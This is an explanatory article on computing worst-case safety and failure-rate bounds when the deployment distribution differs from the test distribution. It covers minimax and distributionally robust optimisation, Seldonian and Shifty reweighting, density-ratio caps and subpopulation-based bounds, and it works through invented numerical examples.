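# Worst-case safety bounds when the deployment distribution is uncertain

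## What does it mean to guarantee safety when future conditions are unknown?

A worst-case safety bound is a number that a system's failure rate, or some other measure of harm, should not exceed under any of a stated set of future conditions. Developers want such bounds because they test a system on one collection of cases and then use it on another. A vision system tested by day may be used at night, and a chatbot tested on this year's questions will get next year's. Unlike an ordinary test result, which describes the cases in the test, the bound covers every mix of cases its makers chose to allow for, but nothing outside that set. Computing it requires statistics to determine what a finite test can establish and optimisation to find the allowed conditions under which the system does worst.

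### A failure rate needs a distribution

The *safety quantity* is the number that has to stay low. It is usually a failure rate, the probability that the system fails on a case drawn at random, but it can also be a gap in error rates between groups of people. The *tolerance* is the highest value that whoever is responsible will accept. The same system can have different safety quantities depending on the distribution from which cases are drawn. The *test distribution*, P, is the distribution that the available data came from. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the distribution of cases that the system meets in use, and nobody knows it when the guarantee is given. R(Q) is the safety quantity under Q.

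Take an invented assistant that fails on 0.2% of routine requests and on 3% of unusual ones. If a share s of all requests is unusual, its overall failure rate is

R(s) = (1 − s) × 0.2% + s × 3%.

In the developer's tests, 10% of requests were unusual, which gives 0.18% + 0.30% = 0.48%. This is well below the 1.5% tolerance, so the assistant passes on the test distribution. Whether it passes in use depends on s, the share of requests that are unusual there.

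The effect can be much larger than this. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a small monitoring program with a fault that only inputs of 50 or more can trigger. They assume that inputs follow a geometric distribution with parameter 0.1, under which small numbers are far more common than large ones. Inputs of 50 or more then make up about 0.57% of the total, so the fault can affect at most that share of runs. Changing the parameter to 0.05 raises the share to about 8.1%, a fourteenfold increase in the maximum failure rate with no change to the code. Ray and Thakkar's method takes the input distribution as given. They argue for estimating failure rates because a single discovered failure proves only that the system can fail, and doesn't show whether it meets a numerical requirement.

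Language models are sensitive in a similar way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with machine-written rewrites and found that rewriting could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The overall rate of harmful answers could therefore change if users phrased the same requests differently. The size of the change would depend on how common each phrasing is under Q.

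### What more testing can and cannot settle

There are two kinds of uncertainty. The developer has seen only finitely many cases from the test distribution P, so even the failure rate on P is known only roughly. This is called sampling uncertainty. Distributional uncertainty is about whether the deployment distribution Q differs from P. *Calibrated inference* (2022), a statistics paper, uses both terms in its subtitle. The distinction matters because the two kinds have different remedies.

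The usual tool for sampling uncertainty is an *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from the data by a rule that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of giving a value at or above the true safety quantity. The 95% describes the rule, so if the developer repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be at or above the true value. More data pull the bound down towards the true value, and the extra data matter most when the system is close to its limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples are needed to certify that a predictor's error rate is at most 10% in each of fifty groups at once, with an 80% chance of success per group. Each group needs 450 examples if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

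All of those examples have to come from the distribution that the certificate is about. Priye and colleagues list this distribution among the things that must be fixed before anyone draws the sample. Collecting another million cases from P gives a developer better estimates of the failure rates for routine and unusual requests, which any worst-case calculation needs, but no information about how many unusual requests will arrive next year. In the invented example, the failure rate in use is still unknown even though the two rates are exact, as if the test had been infinitely large.

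Electricity grid operators check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component, and they can use a quickly computed risk score to decide which checks to skip. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) set the score's cut-off so that, in historical data, violations among the skipped cases stayed within a limit. The load on the network then drifted from its historical level. On the networks that the paper describes as having sharp transitions, the violation rate exceeded the limit, even when the cut-off was adjusted along the way. On another standard test network, where the score separated violations well from safe cases, the rate stayed within the limit. A shift therefore need not break a guarantee computed for the old distribution, but the guarantee can't be used to predict when it will.

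One sensible response is to make tests more like deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used a uniform sample of real traffic to forecast how often a language model would produce disallowed content. Its forecasts beat those from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories. The advantage was less clear among categories whose production rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, where the simulation beat the difficult prompts in two of five and beat the assumption that the previous rate would persist in three of nine. Better forecasts are useful, but they are still estimates based on past traffic. A developer who must promise to keep the rate under 1.5% also needs to know how far the actual mix of traffic could differ from the forecast.

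### How distributions shift

The ways Q can differ from P have standard names. The first three definitions below follow *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

- Under *covariate shift* the inputs change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images goes to work at night.
- Under *label shift* some outcomes become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before; a disease spreads, say, but its symptoms do not change.
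- Under *concept shift* the inputs keep their distribution and the outcomes that go with them change, as when a new tax law makes last year's correct answer wrong.
- Under *demographic shift* the shares of known groups change, and everything inside each group stays as it was.

Treating the assistant's case as a demographic shift, with routine and unusual requests as the two groups, is a strong assumption. It lets the developer apply the 0.2% and the 3% from testing to deployment, so that only s is unknown. If unusual requests also became harder, the 3% would no longer hold, and no calculation over s would reveal it.

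Developers seldom know what kind of distribution shift they are dealing with. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) tested income predictors trained on 2014 data for individual US states on data from 2018. The predictors could become less accurate and less compliant with demographic parity, the requirement that favourable predictions be equally frequent across groups. Over four years, the make-up of a state's population can change, and so can the link between people's characteristics and their income. A guarantee that accounts for only one of these changes may not hold if the other occurs.

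### The worst case over a set

Since Q is unknown, the developer specifies a set of distributions, U, and assumes that it contains Q. U is called the *uncertainty set*, or the ambiguity set in much of the literature. Suppose the assistant's developer assumes that between 5% and 30% of future requests will be unusual. Each share in that range fixes one distribution, and U is the set of all these distributions.

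The failure rate R(s) rises by 0.028 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in s, the share of unusual requests. It is 0.34% when s is 5%, and 0.14% + 0.90% = 1.04% when s is 30%, the largest share allowed. The worst-case failure rate is therefore 1.04%, which is more than twice the test result but below the tolerance of 1.5%.

The general term for this worst value is the *supremum*, the smallest number that no value over the set exceeds. Here it is the maximum, reached at 30%, but we need the general term because a maximum does not always exist. If the developer had assumed a share strictly below 30%, the failure rate could get arbitrarily close to 1.04% without reaching it. There would be no largest failure rate, but the supremum would still be 1.04%.

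In symbols, the developer checks that

sup R(Q) ≤ tolerance, with the supremum taken over all Q in U.

If this holds and the true deployment distribution belongs to U, the system meets its tolerance in deployment. This requires no assumption about which member of U is likely, but it does depend heavily on U containing the true distribution. If 60% of requests turned out to be unusual, the assistant would fail on 1.88% of requests, and the guarantee would be correct but useless because that distribution is outside U. In practice the developer doesn't know the exact rates either, so they must replace R(Q) with an upper confidence bound. The *worst-case bound* is the supremum of that bound over U.

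### From Wald to distributionally robust optimisation

The habit of judging a choice by its worst case entered statistics with Abraham Wald, who outlined the theory in 1939 and connected it with game theory in 1945. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, starts from an unknown distribution that is "merely known to be an element of a given class". One of his examples is a factory lot with an unknown proportion of defective units. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so someone has to accept or reject the lot on the strength of a sample. Each decision rule has a risk, roughly its expected loss plus the cost of the inspection, and the risk depends on the true distribution. Wald's minimax rule picks the decision rule whose largest risk over the class is smallest. (Stated in terms of payoffs instead of losses, the same idea is the maximin rule.)

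Wald modeled the problem as a game against Nature, which picks the distribution. He admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since its choice is unknown. Averaging over the possible distributions would be less pessimistic, but it would require probabilities for them, and Wald observed that in many problems these either do not exist or are unknown to the experimenter. The developer of the assistant is in much the same position with respect to s, but is worse off in one way, because the developer has a sample from P and needs to know about Q, while Wald's inspector samples from the lot being judged.

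*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces robust optimisation to Soyster, who in 1973 proposed replacing the probabilities of uncertain quantities with a set of possible values and planning for the worst value in the set. Researchers neglected the idea for about two decades and took it up again in the late 1990s. Because the method treats every value in the set alike, however improbable, the resulting plans can be too cautious to use.

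Distributionally robust optimisation still uses probabilities but treats the distribution itself as uncertain. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call Herbert Scarf "arguably the first" to work this way. In 1958 Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and chose the order with the best worst-case expected profit. Delage and Ye named the approach in 2010. Rahimian and Mehrotra also point out that it reduces to ordinary stochastic optimisation when the set of distributions considered contains only the true one, and to robust optimisation when the set contains every distribution on the possible values.

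The assistant's worst-case error rate is 0.48% if U contains only the test mix. It rises to 100% if U contains every conceivable distribution over requests, because one of those distributions consists entirely of requests the assistant gets wrong. The same would be true of any system that can fail, so a useful guarantee needs a U that includes more than the test mix but not every distribution.

The set of distributions has also served different purposes. Kuhn and colleagues describe sets centred on the historical data that shrink to zero as more data arrive, until the problem becomes the ordinary one under the true distribution. Shrinking the set makes sense when it accounts for sampling uncertainty, but a larger test does not justify shrinking a set that represents a possible change between testing and use.

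### Certifying a system and choosing one

Most of this theory is about choosing among many options by working out the worst case for each and taking the option whose worst case is least bad. A safety guarantee usually concerns a single existing system, so the only task is to find its worst case and compare that with the tolerance. Kuhn and colleagues call this inner problem, finding the worst distribution for a fixed decision, "nature's subproblem".

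A second invented assistant shows how the two tasks come apart. It fails on 0.6% of routine requests and on 1% of unusual ones.

| Share of unusual requests | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34% | 0.62% |
| 10% (as tested) | 0.48% | 0.64% |
| 30% | 1.04% | 0.72% |

The first assistant does better on the test distribution, but its worst-case rate is higher, so Wald's minimax rule would select the second. Anyone fairly confident that the share of unusual requests will stay below about 17%, where the two rates cross, would have good reason to ignore the rule and keep the first. Certification does not settle the choice, because both assistants stay under 1.5% for every allowed share and therefore pass. With a tolerance of 0.7%, neither would pass, and Wald's rule would still select the second.

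## How does a bound become a function of the assumed distribution?

We assumed that the first assistant's failure rates, 0.2% on routine requests and 3% on unusual ones, were known exactly. A real developer has only test results. Suppose the developer samples 10,000 requests from the test distribution and finds 18 failures among 9,000 routine requests and 30 among 1,000 unusual ones. The observed rates are still 0.2% and 3%, but the true rates could be higher. The developer needs an upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate for every share of unusual requests that might occur in deployment, but has data from only one share, 10%.

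*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem with Shifty, a method that reweights the test results. Shifty was designed to keep classifiers fair when the make-up of a population changes, but the same steps work for a failure rate.

### Selecting a model and then testing it

Shifty extends a framework that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in 2019. They wanted the designers of learning algorithms, and not the users, to carry the burden of preventing bad behaviour. The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and a small probability δ. For a failure rate, g is the rate minus the tolerance. An algorithm a turns data D into a model a(D), and it has to satisfy

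Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Thomas and colleagues called such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. As with a confidence bound, the probability applies to the procedure and not to a particular model, which either meets the tolerance or doesn't. With δ = 5%, at most 5% of runs on fresh data would return an unacceptable model.

The algorithm usually splits the data into two parts. It uses the first to select one candidate model and the second to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. It returns the candidate only if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

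The two parts have to be separate because selection favours models that do well by chance on the data used to select them. Suppose a developer tries 100 unacceptable models, and a safety test wrongly passes each with probability 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. A fresh sample has no such bias towards the chosen model. Repeating the whole procedure brings back part of the problem. Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs, the probability of having returned an unacceptable model can be as high as kδ.

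How the algorithm selects its candidate does not affect the guarantee, but it strongly affects how often a candidate passes. In one of their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the data to select an accurate model that they expect to pass. They double the margin of error when predicting whether a model will pass, because a candidate that barely passes on the selection data may well fail on the remaining data. Giguere and colleagues split the data evenly and penalise candidates whose worst-case bound is above the tolerance.

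"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the safety requirement. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore also requires consistency, meaning that if an acceptable model exists, the probability of returning one must approach 1 as the amount of data grows. With little data and strict requirements, "No Solution Found" may be the only justified output, as *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) acknowledges. More data do not help if no model can meet the requirements. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, an explanation of the framework for non-specialists, gives the example of fairness definitions that no model can satisfy together. Returning no solution does little harm where an older system can stay in use, but Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications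 that require a new decision.

The 5% limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, not the share of returned models that are unacceptable. If every candidate were unacceptable, at most 5% of runs would return a model, but every returned model would be unacceptable.

The assistant already exists, so it is the candidate. All 10,000 requests can go to the safety test, provided that nobody used them to build or tune the assistant.

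### Reweighting the test results

Write T for the group that a test case belongs to, and T′ for the group of a case in deployment. Giguere and colleagues state demographic shift as two assumptions. The first is that at least one group's share changes, and the second is that nothing inside the groups does:

Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) = Pr(X′, Y′, S′ | T′ = t) for every group t.

X stands for the model's input features, Y for the correct answer and S for the attribute by which the user judges fairness. S and T can differ. For example, a university might want a model that treats men and women alike even if the racial mix of its applicants changes. The proof uses only the second assumption, so the guarantee also holds if no shares change.

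Let H be 1 when the system fails and 0 when it doesn't, so that the failure rate is the expected value of H. Let p(t) be the share of group t in testing and q(t) its share in deployment. By the law of total probability, the failure rate in deployment is the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by q(t). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(t) turns this into an average over the test distribution:

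E[H′] = Σ q(t) E[H | T = t]

= Σ p(t) × (q(t) / p(t)) × E[H | T = t]

= E[φ(T) H], where φ(t) = q(t) / p(t).

The weight φ(t) is the *density ratio*, the probability of a case from group t in deployment divided by its probability in testing. If 30% of future requests are unusual, each unusual test case counts 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 times and each routine one 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78 times. The 30 unusual failures then count as 90 and the 18 routine ones as 14. The total is 104 in 10,000, or 1.04%, the same as in the exact calculation.

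Every group that can occur in deployment must have a positive share in testing, because the division by p(t) fails if that share is zero. The theorem as printed requires only that Pr(T = t) ≥ 0, which is true of any probability.

Many safety quantities are conditional on an event. A false-alarm rate, for instance, is the probability of an alarm given that the request was harmless. Call the event ξ in testing and ξ′ in deployment. The weight now has to compare the groups' shares among the cases where the event occurs. Write p(t | ξ) for group t's share of those cases in testing and q(t | ξ′) for its share of them in deployment. The derivation becomes

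E[H′ | ξ′] = Σ q(t | ξ′) E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t]

= Σ q(t | ξ′) E[H | ξ, T = t]

= Σ p(t | ξ) φ(t) E[H | ξ, T = t]

= E[φ(T) H | ξ], with the weight φ(t) = q(t | ξ′) / p(t | ξ).

The second line follows from the assumption that nothing changes inside a group. The numerator of the new weight is not something a user could easily supply, but Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of the deployment shares:

q(t | ξ′) = Pr(ξ | T = t) q(t) / Σ Pr(ξ | T = u) q(u), with the sum over all groups u.

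Suppose the developer cares about failures on medical requests, which make up 5% of routine requests and 20% of unusual ones. In the test, unusual requests are 10% of the total but 0.020 / 0.065 ≈ 31% of the medical ones. If unusual requests rise to 30% of the total, they make up 0.060 / 0.095 ≈ 63% of the medical ones. The weight on an unusual medical request is the ratio of the new medical share to the old one, about 2.05. The unconditional weight of 3 would therefore be too large.

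### The bound at each mix

The weighted outcomes φ(T)H come entirely from test data, and their mean has the deployment failure rate as its expected value. Any standard confidence bound for a mean therefore applies to them. Since the weights depend on the assumed list of group shares, q, so does the bound, which we can write as B(q). Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, the dissertation behind Shifty, derives two versions. With n test cases, and ignoring conditioning events, they are

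Student's t: B(q) = m(q) + t × s(q) / √n

Hoeffding: B(q) = m(q) + r(q) × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

In both, m(q) is the mean of the weighted outcomes. In the first, s(q) is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, about 1.645 for 95% confidence and a large sample. In the second, r(q) is the width of the range of possible weighted outcomes. For a failure that scores 0 or 1, r(q) is the largest weight.

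With two groups, the share of unusual requests determines q. The assistant's 10,000 tests give the following bounds at 95% confidence.

| Share of unusual requests | Largest weight | Weighted failure rate | Student's t bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.06 | 0.34% | 0.43% | 1.63% |
| 10% (as tested) | 1.00 | 0.48% | 0.59% | 1.70% |
| 30% | 3.00 | 1.04% | 1.32% | 4.71% |

At a 30% share, the weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.167. Dividing this by √10,000 and multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.11 at the tested share. The margin grows because the estimate depends mostly on the unusual requests, which are only a tenth of the sample. Hoeffding's margin is 1.22 points when all the weights are 1 and triples when the largest weight is 3.

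Both bounds are highest at 30% within the developer's range of 5% to 30%, so the worst-case bound is 1.32% by the t version and 4.71% by Hoeffding's. With a tolerance of 1.5%, the assistant passes under the t version and fails under Hoeffding's. It would fail under Hoeffding's even if the developer ruled out any shift, because the bound would still be 1.70%. Certifying a 30% share with Hoeffding's version at the same observed rates would take about 640,000 tests. The advantage of Hoeffding's version is that it is valid at any sample size and for any distribution of outcomes in the stated range, while the t version is approximate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*.

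The worst share is easy to find here because each bound rises steadily with the share of unusual requests. With more groups, the worst combination of shares may lie anywhere in the set, so Giguere and colleagues search for it with a numerical optimiser.

### Why no correction for many mixes is needed

The developer has computed a 95% bound for each of the infinitely many shares between 5% and 30%. The 95% guarantee holds without a correction for multiple testing, even though some of these bounds may well be wrong.

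Take the model as fixed, and let R(q) be its true failure rate under the mix q. For any single mix chosen in advance, the construction gives

Pr( R(q) ≤ B(q) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Let q* be the true deployment mix, and assume that it belongs to the uncertainty set U. Then B(q*) is one of the values over which the supremum ranges, so B(q*) ≤ sup B(q). Whenever R(q*) is at most B(q*), it is also at most the supremum. The second event is therefore at least as probable as the first:

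Pr( R(q*) ≤ sup B(q) ) ≥ Pr( R(q*) ≤ B(q*) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof uses the validity of the bound only at q*. Deployment has only one mix, so an error in the bound for another mix does no harm.

This argument requires that q* not depend on the results of the safety test. Changes in the weather or in a country's population meet this condition, but changes made by people who want the system to fail might not. The proof still holds if an adversary chooses the mix of requests after studying the finished model but without seeing the test results. The model came from the first part of the data, so once it is fixed, the adversary's choice is fixed too, and the second part is still a fresh sample. In their experiments, Giguere and colleagues use an adversary of this kind, which chooses the most damaging allowed mix for each model.

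An adversary who has also seen the test results can look for a mix where they happened to flatter the system. At that mix, B(q) may be too low far more than 5% of the time, and the proof above no longer works. A bound that holds for all mixes at once would repair it:

Pr( R(q) ≤ B(q) for every q in U ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the developer fixed U before the test, however, the supremum is still safe without this stronger property. Let q° be the mix in U at which the true failure rate is highest. It depends on the model but not on the test results, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is valid there. In that case, whatever mix the adversary picks,

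R(q*) ≤ R(q°) ≤ B(q°) ≤ sup B(q).

If no mix attains the highest rate, the same argument works with mixes that come arbitrarily close to it. For the assistant, no share in the allowed range is worse than 30%, so a bound that is valid at 30% is valid for every share in that range.

The stronger property is necessary to quote the bound at a single mix chosen after seeing the test results. Without it, if an adversary sees the results and then chooses a mix with 12% unusual requests, the developer can still rely on the worst-case bound of 1.32%, but not on the value of B(q) at 12%. The stronger property can also be necessary when the set and the true mix both depend on the test results, because the set's worst mix is then not fixed in advance.

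### Bounding each group separately

The developer can get a bound for every mix more simply by computing an upper confidence bound for each group's failure rate and averaging the two, weighted by the deployment shares. Each bound is computed at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with at least 95% probability. This follows from the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

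The Clopper–Pearson method gives bounds for a proportion that are valid at any sample size. Here it gives about 0.32% for routine requests and 4.26% for unusual ones. If 30% of requests are unusual, the combined bound is 0.7 × 0.32% + 0.3 × 4.26%, or about 1.50%. This is barely within the assistant's tolerance and higher than the reweighted t bound of 1.32%.

Part of the difference comes from the t version's approximation. Applying the t formula to each group gives 1.42%, so the remaining gap of about 0.1 points comes from treating the groups separately. Each group then needs a stricter confidence level, and adding the two margins allows for unlucky samples in both groups at once. The reweighted calculation pools the errors, which partly cancel.

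With Hoeffding's inequality, separate bounds can instead give a lower result than reweighting. At a 30% share, they combine to 3.33%, compared with 4.71% for the reweighted bound. The reweighted bound is higher because it allows for all 10,000 outcomes to be as large as 3, although only the unusual ones can be. At the tested share of 10%, where the weights are equal, the reweighted bound is lower, at 1.70% compared with 2.20%.

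Separate bounds have other advantages. Once the group bounds hold, the combined bound holds for every mix, so a bound quoted at a single mix stays valid even if an adversary chose that mix after seeing the test results. The developer also doesn't need to know the groups' shares in the test distribution. The main drawback is that many groups require very high confidence in each bound. With fifty groups, each would need a confidence level of 99.9%, and the bounds for small groups would be very loose. For two groups and a plain failure rate, the case for reweighting is modest.

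Some safety quantities, such as the gap in false-alarm rates between men and women, combine several rates and so need a separate interval for each. Giguere and colleagues compute these intervals, use the union bound to make them hold simultaneously, and find the largest value the whole expression could take. The result is valid but can be much too high. Suppose that as the share of older people grows, the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 4% for men and from 1% to 3% for women. The gap is always one point, but the separate intervals allow 4% for men alongside 1% for women, a three-point gap that no single age mix would produce.

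### What the calculation still takes for granted

The t bound is exact only for normally distributed data, and outcomes scored 0 or 1 are never normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, their average is approximately normal in large samples, but the sample size needed depends on how rare the failures are and how unequal the weights are. For the assistant at a 30% share, 30 of the 48 failures count triple, which makes the distribution of weighted outcomes very skewed. If the observed failure rates are the true ones, a standard correction for skewness estimates the t bound's real confidence level at about 93%.

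The t approximation breaks down when a test finds no failures, because the standard deviation is then zero, and so is the bound, at every mix. Yet if 100 unusual requests produce no failures, the exact bound on their failure rate at 95% confidence is almost 3%. The t bound is therefore least reliable for very safe systems tested on few cases. Giguere and colleagues recommend non-approximate intervals when data are scarce.

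The other assumption concerns the weights. Shifty treats their denominators, the groups' shares in the test distribution, as known. If the developer believes that 10% of the sampled population is unusual but the real figure is 9%, the weighted failure rate at a 30% deployment share will average 0.95% instead of 1.04%, and the bound will be too low. Taking the shares from the sample avoids most of this error for a plain failure rate, because the weighted mean then equals the average of the observed group rates, weighted by the deployment shares. But the weights then depend on the same random sample as the outcomes, which the two formulas don't account for. A conditional safety quantity also requires estimating the probability of the event within each group.

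Giguere proposes treating both mixes as uncertain. The user would supply a set P of possible test shares as well as the set of deployment shares, and the algorithm would take the largest bound over all pairs (p, q). The set P could also come from the data, but estimating it would use part of the permitted chance of error. For the assistant, a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval puts the test share of unusual requests between about 9.2% and 10.8%. This uses 1 percentage point of the permitted 5% chance of error and leaves 4 for the failure rate. The worst pair is a test share of 9.2% with a deployment share of 30%, which raises the weight on unusual requests to 3.25 and the t bound to about 1.43%. The earlier proof still works once it accounts for both sources of error. The interval misses the true test share with probability at most 1%, and the bound at the true pair is too low with probability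 about 4%, so the chance that either happens is at most about 5%.

Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, carry out a fuller version of this idea when the groups are the correct labels themselves, such as diagnoses. They have labelled test data and a sample of deployment inputs without labels. Nobody can count the true diagnoses in that sample, but anyone can run the classifier on it and count the predicted ones. The two are linked, because under label shift

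Pr(prediction i in deployment) = Σ Pr(prediction i and label j in testing) × w(j), with the sum over all labels j,

where w(j) is the density ratio for label j. With K labels, this gives K equations for K unknown weights. Every probability in them other than the weights is an estimate, so Si and colleagues put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each one, K² + K in all, and use the union bound to make them hold together. They then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the usual method of removing one unknown at a time, and carry the lower and upper limits through every step. The result is an interval for each weight. The equations need a classifier good enough to tell the labels apart, and ten labels already require 110 intervals. The method also requires a sample of inputs from deployment, which the developer of the assistant will not have until people start using it.

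## What is the worst case if the future only reweights tested cases?

The bounds so far depend on knowing which groups matter and how large each might become. A developer who knows less can still get a guarantee by assuming a limit on how far deployment reweights the tested cases overall. Reweighting can make tested cases more or less common, but an event with probability zero under the test distribution P keeps probability zero under the deployment distribution Q. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover deployments that introduce events testing could never produce. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, because some events occur only in intensive care.

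The density ratio completely describes a reweighting, and is written L here because it can now vary from case to case. L is never negative, and its average over P is 1. As before, H equals 1 for a failure. If E denotes an average over P, the failure rate is p = E[H] in testing and q = E[L × H] in deployment. An uncertainty set is a limit on L, and the worst case is the largest q that the limit allows.

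### Intervals on group shares

The assistant's developer used the simplest limit, which sets a range for each group's share and assumes that nothing changes inside the groups. Finding the worst mix takes slightly more work when there are more than two groups. For example, a hypothetical diagnostic tool gives 1% of patients the wrong diagnosis in testing. It is wrong more often for older patients and for patients who have not had a scan.

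| Patients | Share in testing | Failure rate | Allowed share | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no scan | 10% | 4% | 5–20% | 20% |
| Older, scan | 40% | 1% | 30–50% | 45% |
| Younger, no scan | 10% | 0.8% | 5–20% | 5% |
| Younger, scan | 40% | 0.3% | 30–50% | 30% |

The worst mix gives every group its minimum share, which uses 70% of the total, then assigns the remaining 30 points to the groups with the highest failure rates, filling each to its maximum before moving to the next. Older patients without a scan get 15 points, and older patients with a scan get the other 15. The failure rate is then 0.80% + 0.45% + 0.04% + 0.09% = 1.38%. This method works because the failure rate is a weighted sum of the shares. It does not carry over to a confidence bound whose margin of error also changes with the mix.

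### A cap on the density ratio

A developer who has no list of groups can limit every event at once. Under a cap γ,

Q(A) ≤ γ × P(A) for every event A,

which is equivalent to saying that L never exceeds γ. Giguere recommends caps for users who could not put a number on a statistical divergence. A lender, for example, may want a guarantee that holds as long as real applicants are at most twice as likely to default as those in the data. The cap assumes a good deal more than this, however. It applies to every event, including the ones that the lender has never thought about.

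Failure is an event, so q can be at most γp. A distribution that gives every failure the weight γ and every success the weight (1 − γp) / (1 − p) reaches this value. The worst failure rate is therefore γp, or 100% once γp exceeds 1. If the diagnostic tool fails on 1% of patients and no event becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, the worst failure rate is 1.2%, and the weight of each success falls only slightly, to 0.998.

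The cap has a second interpretation, which makes it easier to judge. If L never exceeds γ, then subtracting Q/γ from P leaves nothing negative, and we can write

P = (1/γ) Q + (1 − 1/γ) Q′

for some other distribution Q′. So Q satisfies the cap exactly when it describes a subpopulation that makes up at least 1/γ of the test distribution. With a cap of 1.2, this is at least five sixths. At worst, deployment lacks one sixth of the tested cases and every missing case is a success, which raises the failure rate from 1% to 1% ÷ 5/6 = 1.2%.

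In finance, the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes is called the *conditional value at risk*. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, note that it equals the worst expected loss under a density-ratio cap of 1/α. If the loss only records whether a failure occurred, and the failure rate p is below α, then all failures fall within the worst share and both quantities equal p/α. The link is more useful when failures differ in severity. The worst case then contains the most severe outcomes, so it depends on how severity is distributed as well as on how often failures occur.

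*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) starts from the size of the subpopulation. One of its examples is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors differed much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone, and a developer could easily fail to list the combination that matters. To protect patients of every race who are 50 or older, the paper suggests setting α to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% and corresponds to a cap of 20.

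Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find the smallest subpopulation size, α*, at which the worst loss is still acceptable. For a plain failure rate p, α* is p divided by the tolerance. If the diagnostic tool has a tolerance of 1.5%, α* is two thirds, so the guarantee covers every subpopulation that includes at least two thirds of the tested patients. They would call a model with such a large α* brittle.

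A cap on all events does little to limit conditional rates. Suppose the hospital cares about the failure rate among older patients without a scan, who are 10% of the test distribution. The tool fails on 4% of them, or 0.4% of all patients. A cap of 1.2 allows these failures to grow to 0.48% of all patients. It also allows the successes in the same group to disappear, because it doesn't limit how rare an event can become and the other 90% of patients can increase enough to replace them. The failure rate in the group would then be 100%. To bound a conditional rate, the developer has to apply the cap to the distribution within the group, which limits the failure rate here to 4.8%. Giguere likewise states KL limits for the conditional distributions.

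### Fixing what should stay the same

The cap allows a subpopulation to be selected by outcome. Among patients with the same age, history and scan result, the subpopulation can include only those the tool misdiagnosed. If those failures are random, no real change in the patients would select them this way.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, illustrate the problem with a small regression task. Outcomes are noisy in 85% of their data and noise-free in the other 15%. When both inputs and outcomes may shift, the worst subpopulation consists mostly of points where the noise happens to make the loss large. When only the inputs may shift, it consists of inputs on which the model does badly on average. The worst-case loss is higher when both may shift, unless the inputs determine the outcome. Duchi and colleagues therefore consider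 allowing joint shifts too conservative for many purposes.

The remedy is to let only chosen attributes shift. Li and colleagues choose a set of attributes, W, and replace each case's loss with the average loss among cases that share its value of W. The worst case is the conditional value at risk of those averages. If W contains everything, including the correct answer, the result is the same as under the unrestricted cap. Including fewer attributes in W reduces the set of future distributions that the bound considers.

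Subbaswamy and colleagues also let the user hold some variables fixed. They split the data into fixed variables Z, shifting variables W and the remaining variables V, and factor the test distribution as

P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z).

Only the middle factor may change. In the leading example, W is whether a clinician orders a laboratory test, and Z is the patient information the clinician uses to decide. The worst case is then a hospital that treats the same patients but orders the test differently. Finding it means selecting the same proportion of cases at every value of Z, choosing those with the highest average loss.

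For the diagnostic tool, the three kinds of cap give these worst failure rates.

| Cap | Everything may shift | Age and scanning may shift | Only scanning may shift, given age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20% | 1.14% | 1.07% |
| 2 | 2.00% | 1.60% | 1.35% |
| 10 | 10.00% | 4.00% | 2.40% |

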